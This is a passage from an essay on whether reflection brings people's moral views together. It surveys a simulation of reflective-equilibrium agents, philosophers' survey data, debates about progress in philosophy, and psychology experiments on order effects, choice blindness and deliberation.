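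Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the simulation with many combinations of settings. They varied the share of cases with intuitions from 2% to 100%, and the strength of an agent's preference for its usual response from 90% to 100%. They also varied whether the agents began with the same rule, met the cases in the same order, and agreed on which features were most important.

When the ten agents began with different rules and shared little else, they reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. Starting from the same rule greatly reduced that number, but the agents still tended to diverge, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each intuition could create another conflict that agents might resolve differently. Agents that mostly changed their tolerance reached the fewest different equilibria, partly because they had fewer options, but some of them tightened their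 standards so much that they ended up accepting no cases.

The agents did well at reaching agreement when they shared almost everything, namely the starting rule, the way of handling conflicts, the ranking of features, the proportion of cases with intuitions, and the order of the cases. Even then, agreement was not certain, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider it very unlikely that real people would ever share so much. When the agents failed to agree, their final rules usually did not overlap substantially.

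In some runs, they also gave the intuitions a pattern, so that only cases with a certain feature could seem acceptable and only cases without it could seem unacceptable. The pattern helped guide agents to the same rule, as a moral truth that people could partly see might do, when they had intuitions about few of the cases. It made no noticeable difference when they had intuitions about more than roughly a tenth of them.

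Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that their simplifications make agreement easier, so real people should do no better than the simulated agents. This argument is most convincing about whether each agent reaches an equilibrium. The ban on overturning earlier verdicts makes that easier, but it also makes every early choice permanent, which may well make agents less likely to agree with each other. Rawls allowed people to revise even their firmest convictions. In his version, the second agent could go back to the costly rescue, decide that it had accepted the case too quickly, and lower its tolerance after all. Baumgaertner and Lassiter acknowledge something close to this when they describe a trade-off between guaranteeing that each agent reaches an equilibrium and allowing the agents to reach the same one.

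The model also omits most of what Rawls and Daniels meant by wide reflective equilibrium. Each agent has one rule and can't consider rival theories or ask, as Singer does, where an intuition came from. Baumgaertner and Lassiter contrast their approach with a 2021 model by Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun, in which an agent sees all the sentences at once and looks for a systematic theory that accounts for its commitments, while staying fairly faithful to the commitments it started with. Baumgaertner and Lassiter leave open whether such agents would agree more often.

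The largest omission is that the agents never talk to each other. Real people read one another's arguments and point out cases that others have missed, and judges are bound by earlier courts' decisions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who exchanged information would agree much faster and more reliably, and that a few influential agents would further reduce the number of equilibria. They also mention a philosophy teacher who presents a thought experiment and tells the class which answer most people accept. This makes the students more likely to agree with one another, but their agreement adds little reason to believe the answer.

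## What philosophy's record shows

The record of professional philosophers is the closest thing there is to a real-world test of reflection. Philosophers argue with each other, spend decades on the same questions, and can revise any view they hold, whereas Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated agents reflect alone and can't take back a verdict.

### What philosophers believe

The best evidence about philosophers' opinions comes from two surveys by David Bourget and David Chalmers. In 2009 they put 30 questions to the members of 99 leading departments in North America, Europe and Australasia, most of which specialise in the analytic philosophy of the English-speaking world. About 47% (931 people) replied. They report a larger survey, from 2020, in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). They invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world, and 1,785 (23%) answered at least 50 of 100 questions.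 PhilPapers, the online philosophy index that hosts the surveys, lists the 2020 survey as its most recent.

In 2020, 62% of the philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 26% toward anti-realism. But the realists disagree about what moral truths are like. On a more detailed question that fewer people answered, 32% chose a realism that treats moral facts as natural facts, and 27% chose non-naturalism, Parfit's view.

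Respondents could endorse more than one theory of right and wrong, but no theory had a majority. Virtue ethics, which starts from what a good person would be like, had the most support, at 37%. Another 32% endorsed deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would have better results, and 31% endorsed consequentialism. The shares who endorsed only one theory were 25% for virtue ethics, 20% for deontology and 21% for consequentialism.

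Philosophers agree more about some particular cases. Robert Nozick's experience machine would give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives while they floated in a tank. Of the philosophers surveyed, 13% would enter it and 77% would not. This fits their answers about well-being, where 13% chose hedonism, 19% the satisfaction of desires, and 53% a list of several things that are good for people whether or not they want them. On practical questions, 82% thought abortion in the first three months permissible and 75% thought capital punishment impermissible, but they split almost evenly over eating meat.

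Agreement about cases might show that reflection works better on cases than on theories, or that most philosophers share the outlook of the universities that employ them. We can't tell which from the survey, because it had no question about what people believed before they studied philosophy. The respondents may also differ from the three quarters who didn't complete the survey. Bourget and Chalmers adjusted for gender and field, which changed few results by more than three percentage points, but they had little other information about the nonrespondents. Neither survey had a question about population ethics.

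Some philosophers from the 2009 departments answered both surveys. The shares below count only people who chose a single option, and the rest gave another answer or none.

| View, among the same people | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| Moral anti-realism | 30.6% | 27.6% |
| Consequentialism | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| Deontology | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| Virtue ethics | 16.0% | 18.7% |

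After eleven more years of work, these people were no closer to agreeing on a single moral theory. The gap between the most and least popular theories shrank from about 13 percentage points to 5, and the share who did not choose just one of the three theories rose from 32% to 37%. Some of that rise may have occurred because the 2020 form made it easier to endorse several views. The largest swing was on the trolley problem, where the share who would not turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one rose from 6% to 11%. This may partly reflect question order, since the 2020 survey added a related case.

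Bourget and Chalmers say that most swings among these people were under 2%, which tends to confirm that philosophers rarely change their minds. But a swing is a net change. If ten realists and ten anti-realists had converted each other, the survey would have recorded no swing. So the figures leave open how often individuals change their minds, but they show that the changes mostly cancel out, and views can converge only if more people move toward a position than away from it.

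### Chalmers on convergence

Eleven years is a short time in philosophy. Chalmers considers a longer period in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) and argues that there has been no "large collective convergence to the truth" on the big questions, such as whether there is a god, how mind and body are related, and what the fundamental principles of morality are. He counts a question as big if people in the field considered it big at the start of the period. Convergence is the increase in agreement over the period, and he calls it large if it matches the increase in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology.

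Chalmers's argument has two premises. The first is that there has not been large convergence on the big questions of philosophy. The second is that without large convergence, there has not been large convergence to the truth. The second premise is not trivial, because "large" is measured against convergence in science. It could fail if scientists had mostly converged on falsehoods while philosophers had converged a little on truths. Chalmers thinks that agreement among scientists is at least as likely as agreement among philosophers to be agreement on the truth.

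For the first premise, Chalmers relies partly on the 2009 survey. The only view with over 80% support was that there is an external world and we can know about it. On 23 of the 30 questions, the leading view had less than 60%. He also compares two lists of problems. David Hilbert set out 23 problems in 1900, and mathematicians have clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of its problems. The comparison is only suggestive, since Hilbert could choose problems that looked solvable. Chalmers admits that a proper test would need surveys from 1809 and 1909, in philosophy and in the sciences.

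Philosophy may still make progress, and Chalmers thinks it obviously does. Philosophers have converged somewhat on big questions, such as toward atheism, though theists would consider that a step backward. Individuals or small groups may also have found the truth without persuading everyone else. And philosophers have converged on many smaller claims, often that some theory is false. For example, few still think that knowledge is simply justified true belief.

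Chalmers allows that philosophers may have reached a consensus on some moral questions, such as whether all people are equal. This matters for anyone who hopes to settle human values, because the question is a large one and Aristotle got it wrong. But Chalmers notes that philosophers may only have followed the rest of society here. If so, whatever changed people's minds deserves more credit than philosophical argument.

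### Stoljar's reply

Stoljar argues in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?* that philosophers have solved the problems that occupied Descartes and Hume and now debate other problems on the same topics. He is answering the usual complaint that they still debate the old ones.

Descartes argued that thought can't be a function of matter. He took matter to be only extension in space, which geometry lets us understand completely, and he thought it clear that extension couldn't think. Later philosophers and scientists concluded that matter fills space and is not the same as extension. They could then agree with Descartes that extension alone can't produce thought and still hold that matter does. People still ask how matter could produce consciousness, but Stoljar counts that as a new problem because it doesn't depend on Descartes's idea of matter.

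Hume's problem was how anyone can reasonably conclude that all emeralds are green from having seen only green ones. In Stoljar's account, Hume assumed that a belief about unobserved things is reasonable only if it follows logically from observations. Hardly any philosopher now accepts that, since observations can also support a conclusion by making it probable. In a more recent case, described in a post on OUPblog, philosophers of history asked how historical events could have causes if causes require strict laws and history has none. Donald Davidson and others then argued that causes and laws are less tightly connected than the question assumed.

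According to Stoljar, many philosophical problems consist of three plausible claims that can't all be true. One sets a limit on what can be true or reasonable to believe, another says that something would exceed the limit, and the third says that the thing exists. Philosophers solve such a problem by giving up one of the claims, usually the limit. Critics call this merely negative progress, but when claims conflict, any solution has to reject something. Critics also object that a new problem always turns up, but Stoljar points out that this happens in every field. A historian who explains the Second World War by the First can then ask what caused the First.

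He concedes that his optimism would be in trouble if the new problem were really the old one reworded. A reply to him, *Is There Progress in Philosophy? The Case for Taking History Seriously*, argues that some disputes about the mind have stayed essentially the same since the seventeenth century.

### A test from population ethics

Population ethics provides an example that, unlike Stoljar's, is about value. On the total view, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members are all very happy. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He looked for a theory, which he called Theory X, that would avoid it without implying anything just as hard to accept. He didn't find one, but he hoped that others would.

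In 1989 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that Theory X is impossible. His proof comes down to four conditions that no theory can meet together:

1. **Mere addition.** Adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make things worse.
2. **Equality with a higher total.** If two outcomes contain the same people, and in one of them everyone is equally well off and total well-being is higher, that outcome is better.
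3. **Transitivity.** If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.
4. **No Repugnant Conclusion.** A population of very happy people can be better than any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.

Suppose a life at level 100 is wonderful, one at level 1 is barely worth living, and one at 0 isn't worth living. World A has a million people at 100. World A+ has the same million at 100 and another 999 million at 1, for a total welfare of 1,099 million. World Z has the same billion people as A+, all at 1.1, for a total welfare of 1,100 million. Z is better than A+ by the second condition, and A is better than Z by the fourth. So A is better than A+ by the third condition, but the first implies that it isn't.

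By Stoljar's standard this is progress, and it was quick. Parfit asked which theory could satisfy all of his requirements, and a proof five years later showed that none could. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has since proved several similar theorems, some from weaker conditions. Philosophers now ask instead which condition to give up.

The resemblance to Descartes and Hume ends here, because philosophers have given up different claims. Huemer accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, Larry Temkin questions transitivity, and others reject mere addition, for example because they think an extra life improves the world only if it is well above the level at which life is worth living. The theorem also doesn't settle the disagreement between Narveson and Pummer. Neither thinks that an extra happy person makes things worse, so both would presumably accept mere addition and have to give up something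 else.

In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists, including Ng, Broome and MacAskill, agreed in a joint statement in the journal *Utilitas* that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, but they did not agree on which theory is right. Chalmers would expect convergence on a small claim like this, about what does not refute a theory. Stoljar can also fairly call it progress, but anyone deciding whether to fill other planets with people needs an answer to the successor question, which may have a successor of its own.

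### Why philosophers still disagree

The questions may simply be hard. If so, further reflection should help, though slowly, and smaller questions should be settled before larger ones. Population ethics fits this quite well. Specialists should also be nearer the truth than other philosophers, but this is hard to check. In the 2020 survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 17% of everyone else. Perhaps they know the arguments better, but religious people are also more likely to choose the subject. Bourget and Chalmers say that their data don't show whether specialising changes people's views or people's views determine what they specialise in.

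Colin McGinn gives a more pessimistic explanation in *Problems in Philosophy* (1993). He thinks that the human mind is good at understanding things as parts that combine according to rules, as in geometry and grammar, and that some philosophical problems can't be understood in this way. The answers exist, and might even seem obvious to a different kind of mind, but people lack the concepts for them. If he is right, more human reflection on these problems will produce more theories but no solutions. McGinn's main examples are problems such as consciousness, free will and the self. It is less clear that ethics belongs with them, since people can easily understand both sides of the dispute about happy people but lack a reason everyone would accept for choosing between them.

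Philosophers may also be solving problems that stop counting as philosophy once they are solved. Physics, psychology, logic, linguistics and economics all grew partly out of philosophy. If so, the problems that remain are a biased sample, and people who reflect further could expect to solve more, though those problems would also stop counting as philosophy. Chalmers replies that the questions these fields resolved were a small fraction of the big questions of 1809 or 1909. The explanation also seems less promising for ethics, because a science of well-being could measure how people feel without establishing whether feelings are all that matters. However, some moral questions, such as whether slavery is just, have stopped counting as open problems without becoming part of a science.

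Perhaps philosophers disagree because their profession rewards dissent. They can publish an objection to a famous argument but not a paper that merely agrees with it. If so, philosophers should agree more in private, and reflection should go better among people who gain nothing by being original. The surveys are a rough test of this, because they were anonymous by default and answering them didn't earn anyone a publication. The respondents still disagreed. A defender of the explanation can reply that people who spend years attacking a view come to sincerely disbelieve it.

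*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) observes that philosophers publish far more than they used to and still don't converge on the big questions. According to the London School of Economics's summary of the paper, progress may instead happen within small research communities, so in a sense many big questions may already have answers. But if Kantians have one answer and consequentialists another, an outsider still has to decide which community to believe.

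Finally, there may be no answer. A realist who thinks a particular question has no answer would expect careful people to keep disagreeing until they noticed that nothing favours either side. An idealizing subjectivist who thinks the answer varies from person to person would expect thoughtful people to become more settled in their own views but no closer to agreement. Helen Beebee draws a related lesson about philosophy as a whole. She thinks philosophers should stop aiming at knowledge and look for "equilibria" that can withstand examination, as Shan (2022) reports in *The unexamined philosophy is not worth doing*.

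We would expect roughly the same two thousand years of disagreement whether the questions were very hard, were beyond human minds, or had no answers. The long record is therefore weaker evidence for any of these explanations than it first appears. A big moral question that argument alone had settled would help tell them apart, and equality is the best candidate only if argument is what settled it.

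### Millgram's explanation

Millgram (2011), in *Relativism, Coherence, and the Problems of Philosophy*, thinks that philosophers fail because they try to solve their problems separately, when anyone working on one soon has to solve another first. Suppose you want to know whether values are objective, and decide that they are like colours, which depend on how things would look to observers. You then need an account of claims about what would happen in other circumstances. On a standard account, such a claim is true if it holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours. To judge similarity, you have to decide which features of a world matter most, and for that you may need the account of value you were looking for.

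Millgram claims that nearly every philosophical problem leads to all the others in this way. As evidence, he points out that frustrated philosophers have from time to time replaced the old problems with a single new question. Descartes asked what method would guarantee certainty, and the logical positivists of the twentieth century asked what statements mean. Each time, answering the new question turned out to require answers to the old ones. After the positivists, this became clear in well under a century. Millgram makes exceptions for trivial problems and for those that arise only from the jargon of a period.

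If Millgram is right, philosophy is like a crossword in which every clue has two possible answers. Someone who works on one clue at a time will learn only that certain answers are wrong, or that one is right if another is. Millgram thinks philosophy has mostly produced negative and conditional results like these. Further work on population ethics alone should therefore yield more theorems about which conditions conflict, but no agreement about which one to drop.

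Millgram thinks it is a mistake to conclude, when several complete systems seem to fit, that each is true relative to its starting points. A conclusion depends on its premises, but accepting the premises doesn't make the conclusion true. If two systems fit equally well, the problem is unsolved. Street could answer that a person's values are more than premises, because on her view they determine which claims about that person's reasons are true. Millgram himself allows for relativism where there is this kind of dependence, as in fashion.

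Problems with circular constraints often have a single best solution, so going round in a circle also doesn't show that there are several equally good ones. But the best solution may be hard to find. If each of 100 questions had just two possible answers, there would be about 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Millgram points out that many problems of this type have no known shortcut. If philosophy is one of them, two thousand years would have been far too little time to find the best solution.

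The 2020 survey found little sign that philosophers' opinions on these closely connected problems are themselves closely connected. The ten most informative answers together explained only about 12% of the variation in the rest. Bourget and Chalmers caution that the result depends heavily on which questions they asked, and Millgram could reply that modern specialists seldom work out a whole system. Still, the finding suggests that MacAskill and Moorhouse's free parameters may be largely independent of each other, which would make complete agreement less likely.

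Better algorithms might make the search feasible, and Millgram considers handing the whole problem to a computer, but he doubts that this would end the disputes. Before the computer could start, philosophers would have to agree on how their problems constrain one another, how much weight each constraint deserves, and what makes one set of answers more coherent than another. Coherence is itself a traditional philosophical problem, so they would have to solve the other problems to specify it.

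## What experiments show about moral reflection

Experiments can test on a small scale how reflection affects moral judgments, which surveys of philosophers can't do. Experimenters can choose at random who stops to think, who hears an argument, or who reads which example first. They can then check whether reflection changes people's judgments, makes those judgments more stable, and leads people to agree more.

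### Order effects among philosophers

A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man into its path. Many people would flip the switch but not push the man. The usual defence of these judgments is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect.

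Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, varied which case people read first in a test of more than 300 philosophers and two comparison groups of non-philosophers. The order affected the philosophers' ratings about as much as the non-philosophers'. Of the philosophers who read a Push case first, 73% gave both cases the same rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 54% of those who read a Switch case first. People who had just condemned pushing tended to condemn flipping the switch too, while people who had just accepted flipping the switch still objected to pushing.

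The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of those who saw Switch before Push later endorsed the doctrine of the double effect, against 46% of those who saw Push first. Everyone had read every case by the time they were asked about the doctrine, so only the order differed. The questionnaire also had a pair of cases about moral luck, such as two equally reckless drunk drivers, only one of whom kills somebody. When the order of both pairs favoured treating the cases in each pair differently, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both orders favoured treating them alike. Among people with a philosophy PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

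A commenter on the post objected that reflective equilibrium requires philosophers to fit their principles to their judgments about cases. Schwitzgebel replied that the problem is what influences those judgments. If a philosopher accepts a principle because it fits her judgments, and her judgments depend on which case she happened to read first, then her principle depends on that too. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated agents ended up with different rules for much the same reason.

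In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. They asked a random half to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This group took about twice as long as the rest, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case. Instead of Push, some participants read Drop, a case in which pulling a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor.

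| Share who rated both cases the same | Switch came first | Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

Chance could explain both the larger shift among ethicists and the slight tendency for philosophers as a whole to shift less than other academics. But if training made much difference, it would very probably have shown up in a sample this large. The shift was no smaller among people who already knew the cases, claimed expertise in them, or reported having had a stable opinion beforehand, as 40% of the philosophers did.

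Telling people to reflect changed their answers. After a minute or two of thought, the reflective group gave the two cases the same rating 39% of the time, compared with 54% for the others. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that the order of the cases influenced the reflective group any less.

The same participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people, and participants could either save 200 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. In the first disaster they read about, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many would die, but 32% did when equivalent options described how many would be saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. In the second disaster they read about, the answers moved closer to an even split. This is evidence against the explanation that people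 preferred the certain option because they took "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, since that reading should have had the same effect on both disasters.

In 2012, the order in which philosophers saw the cases appeared to affect whether they endorsed the doctrine of the double effect. In the new study, order made little difference, with 59% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsing the doctrine and 62% of those who saw it second. But only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few to show whether the earlier result was a fluke. The evidence that order affects verdicts on cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it affects principles.

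### What the order effects mean for expertise

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, the philosopher Regina Rini says she thinks these experiments test the wrong thing. She points out that the cases are familiar to philosophers and new to most other people, so the two groups have different tasks. If Peter Singer were asked whether it is consistent to save a drowning child and give nothing to famine relief, he would remember the answer he has been giving for decades instead of working one out, and the order of the questions could hardly change it.

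The philosophers who show order effects, if any do, are probably those without a settled answer to remember. Rini sees no great harm in that, provided that they don't build theories on those reactions, which Rawls's filter for considered judgments is meant to remove. Even if philosophers' intuitions are no better than anyone else's, philosophers might be better at knowing which ones to discard.

The 2015 study counts against this, because philosophers who said their opinions were stable were just as susceptible to order effects. Rini has replied that asking philosophers whether their views are stable is a poor test, since few professionals like to call their own views unstable. She would rather test philosophers who rely on a particular intuition in their work and consider it reliable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the classic papers on the trolley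 problem, would change her verdict with the order of the cases, but they have no data showing how much expertise that stability requires.

Two other critics, Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood, observe that perception is subject to order effects too, yet nobody concludes that people should stop trusting their eyes. This is a fair objection to rejecting all moral intuitions. But the size of the effects matters, and shifts of 10 to 20 percentage points are large for a profession that tests theories against such cases. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed the order effects in philosophers. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists for five biases and found some of them, though the ethicists did slightly better than laypeople in certain cases.

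### Asking the same people again

Moral judgments also change when nobody manipulates anything. In an online study, researchers asked 288 people, nearly all British, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six scenarios. About a week later they asked again, after changing the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognise. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would mean a perfect match. On average across the scenarios, 49% of people changed their rating on the seven-point scale, and 14% moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. Those who switched sides moved by an average of 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale.

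Most people appear to hold fairly steady views with an occasional lapse, and these figures don't seem to come from a few erratic people. If everyone had a 14% chance of switching sides on each scenario, independently of the others, about 40% of people would switch on none of the six, which is close to the 46% observed.

The researchers brought 241 of the participants back for a third round to check whether people had changed their answers for good reasons. People who had changed their answer to a scenario were more likely than others to change it again, whereas someone who has found a good reason should normally keep the new answer. Only 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the scenarios had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-mindedness did not change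 their answers more often.

Some of this instability may come from careless answers to an online survey. A doctor with one ventilator and several patients would presumably think harder. But a correlation of 0.66 is typical of questionnaires about moral judgment, including those that don't use trolley problems. The study also included no professional philosophers. Rawls's filter would remove judgments that change from one week to the next, but only if people notice the changes, and after a week they may not remember what they said.

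### Defending answers they had not given

Some people don't notice a change even after a few minutes. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people walking through a park in Sweden to fill in a survey on a clipboard, rating 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles. The others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

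The trick clipboard had some of the statements on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants turned that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there, leaving the opposite statements on the page. Someone who had agreed that the surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed in this way.

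Of the 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer. Hall and colleagues then gave transcripts of the explanations to three raters who didn't know the original answers. The raters unanimously judged that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. The average unnoticed reversal covered 4.4 points on the scale, so at least some of the original answers were not close to neutral. Even when the original answer was at either end of the scale, people missed the reversal nearly a third of the time. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing reversals.

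Some participants may have noticed the reversals and kept quiet to avoid embarrassment. The experimenters tried to prevent this by giving them as much time as they wanted, promising not to judge their views, and asking several times afterwards whether anything had seemed odd. They counted anyone who then claimed that something had felt wrong as having noticed. Most of those who had missed the reversals seemed surprised when they saw how the trick worked. Some people who heard the experimenter say "so you do agree that..." may still have gone along with it because they trusted the sheet of paper more than their memory.

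The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that moral judgments are gut feelings that people justify afterwards. If they were, Hall and colleagues point out, a reversed answer should have felt wrong. They suggest that argument may play a larger part in forming moral attitudes than this idea implies, because people seem to have persuaded themselves by explaining an answer they believed was theirs. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people in other choice-blindness experiments even came to like a rejected option more after mistaking it for the one they had chosen.

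This is a problem for anyone who reflects by looking for reasons to support her own opinion. A participant who found good reasons for surveillance might have found equally good reasons against it if the paper slip had stayed where it was. So defending a view fluently is poor evidence that someone holds it because of the reasons she gives.

### Whether thinking harder changes moral beliefs

Psychologists often measure how reflective people are with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. According to Nick Byrd's 2021 review *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy*, these tests and philosophical reflection both involve holding back a first response and consciously reconsidering it.

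People who do well on reflection tests, such as the bat-and-ball puzzle, are more likely to be atheists or agnostics, to have liberal political preferences, and to accept harming one person to prevent a greater harm. People with more training in philosophy also do better on these tests. If reflective people tended to reach the same moral views, that would be some evidence that reflection leads people's values to converge. But Byrd reports that researchers have also linked reflection to judgments that forbid harming one person to prevent a greater harm, that several attempts to replicate the links have failed, and that some links appear only in certain countries. Even a reliable correlation would not show that reflection produced the beliefs, and doing well on these puzzles doesn't guarantee that someone has reflected well about God or morality.

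Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene tried to make people more reflective (*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, 2012). In one experiment, people who solved tricky puzzles before reading moral dilemmas were more willing to accept harm to one person for the sake of several than people who solved the puzzles afterwards.

Their other experiment used a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt about an adult brother and sister who secretly sleep together once, use contraception and come to no harm. Some participants read a weak argument that this was acceptable because it added to the love in the world. Others read a stronger argument that people feel disgust at incest because inbreeding causes birth defects, which were not a risk here. The two arguments had similar effects when participants had to answer at once. When participants had to think for two minutes first, those given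 the stronger argument judged the couple less harshly than those given the weaker one.

Defenders of reflection would hope for this result, since people responded to the quality of an argument when they had time to think. The stronger argument also resembles the one that de Lazari-Radek and Singer use to cast doubt on some instincts about family. But the result comes from one odd story and a brief delay. Byrd describes the effects of most later attempts to make people more reflective as underwhelming when it comes to their philosophical judgments, including those in a 2014 study by Paxton and Greene themselves. In a few cases the effect was the opposite of what the earlier correlations had suggested. Asking people to think harder probably changes their judgments less than giving them something new to think about.

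### A class on eating meat

Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether a fuller kind of reflection affected what people did. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), they assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion led by a teaching assistant.

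The researchers had usable later questionnaires from 1,032 students. In the meat group, 43% agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity group. They also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of the meat group's purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat, and afterwards 45% did. The charity group's figure stayed at 52%. In a later study of other classes, the same researchers again found that students ate less meat after studying the ethics of eating it.

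This is some of the best evidence that moral argument can change what people do, because the receipts record what students bought, not what they said about themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people might accept a moral conclusion and carry on as before, but at least some of these students changed what they bought. However, the researchers could not tell whether the article, the video or the discussion caused the change. A student might also have bought less meat because others in the discussion disapproved of it.

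The class did not bring the students closer to agreement. If 29% of a group agree with a statement, two members picked at random will disagree about it roughly 41% of the time, and this rises to about 49% if 43% of the group agree. Persuading more people of a minority view increases disagreement until half the group holds it, and reduces disagreement after that. One class is too short to show whether the arguments would eventually persuade most of the students.

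### Whether discussion brings people together

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to find out what the public would think if it were better informed. A representative sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefing papers, discusses the issues in small moderated groups, questions experts, and answers the survey again. In 2019, he and his colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters together for *America in One Room*, a long weekend of discussion about immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group answered the same questions without attending.

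Democrats and Republicans started far apart on a number of proposals and ended up closer together on most of them. For example, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Participants also felt less hostile toward the other party afterward.

Discussion can push groups further apart when people talk only to those who already agree with them. In a Colorado experiment reported in 2007, Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie had about 60 people discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, with residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs in separate groups. After talking, the members of each group agreed more with each other, but the liberal groups had become more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. Someone who studied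 only one group would have seen its members converge and missed the widening gap between the two cities.

So the agreement in Fishkin's poll may owe a great deal to balanced papers, a moderator and a mixed group. Those are sensible conditions for reflection, and a defender of convergence can say that reflection should require them. A more serious problem is that the poll was about policy. A Republican who learns that deportation would cost more than he thought can change his mind about it without changing his values. Narveson and Pummer have no such facts left to learn about Broome's two worlds, and nobody has shown that a weekend of moderated discussion would bring them closer to agreement.

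### From hours to years

More time would probably remove some of the instability. If the week-to-week changes are random errors, averaging a person's many judgments of the same case should cancel them out. With a correlation of 0.66 between single judgments, the correlation between two averages of *k* judgments each would be 0.66*k* / (1 + 0.66(*k* − 1)), or about 0.95 for ten judgments. Real judgments would not be fully independent, because people remember their earlier answers. Still, a person who returned to a question over several years would have a much steadier opinion than someone who answered once.

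Averaging can't remove an influence that is the same every time. The philosopher Michael Otsuka raised the possibility of such an influence in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post. Suppose a trolley can be diverted onto a track that loops back toward the five people, so that it would still kill them if the body of one person on the loop did not stop it. Most moral philosophers think diverting it is permissible. Otsuka wonders whether they think so because Thomson first presented the looping track alongside the ordinary Switch case. When he showed students a similar case after one like Push, most of those who ventured an opinion said that killing the one person was wrong. If he is right, decades of careful work could have preserved the effect of how Thomson first presented the case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers and saw no strong link between the order in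 which authors present the cases and what they conclude, though this would not reveal an influence that all the authors shared.

Experiments like these can also help people reflect better. Checking for effects of order and wording is the kind of test for distortion that Parfit needed. If someone's answer about the gamble on 800 lives depends on whether the question mentions deaths or survivors, something has gone wrong, even if we don't know whether the gamble is right. People with years to reflect could go through the arguments in several orders, state each option in several ways, and distrust any verdict that varied. We don't yet know whether philosophers who knew about the order effect would correct for it. Schwitzgebel thought telling them might even make it worse, by making them more anxious to be consistent.

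These studies cannot measure a slow pull toward agreement. In the random-walk model, such a pull hardly shows in the first few steps, and an hour in a classroom or a weekend in a conference hotel is at most a few steps. A study that could detect it would have to give people the same arguments in different orders, follow them for years, and check whether the distance between their views stopped growing.

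## Whether better reasoners could settle what philosophers have not

The philosophers and volunteers in these surveys and experiments were all human, and humans may not be very good at philosophy. In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) that Forethought quotes, Nick Bostrom suggests that progress on philosophy's oldest problems may be slow because the human cortex is badly suited to the work. He adds that the most celebrated philosophers may be "like dogs walking on their hind legs", barely able to do philosophy.

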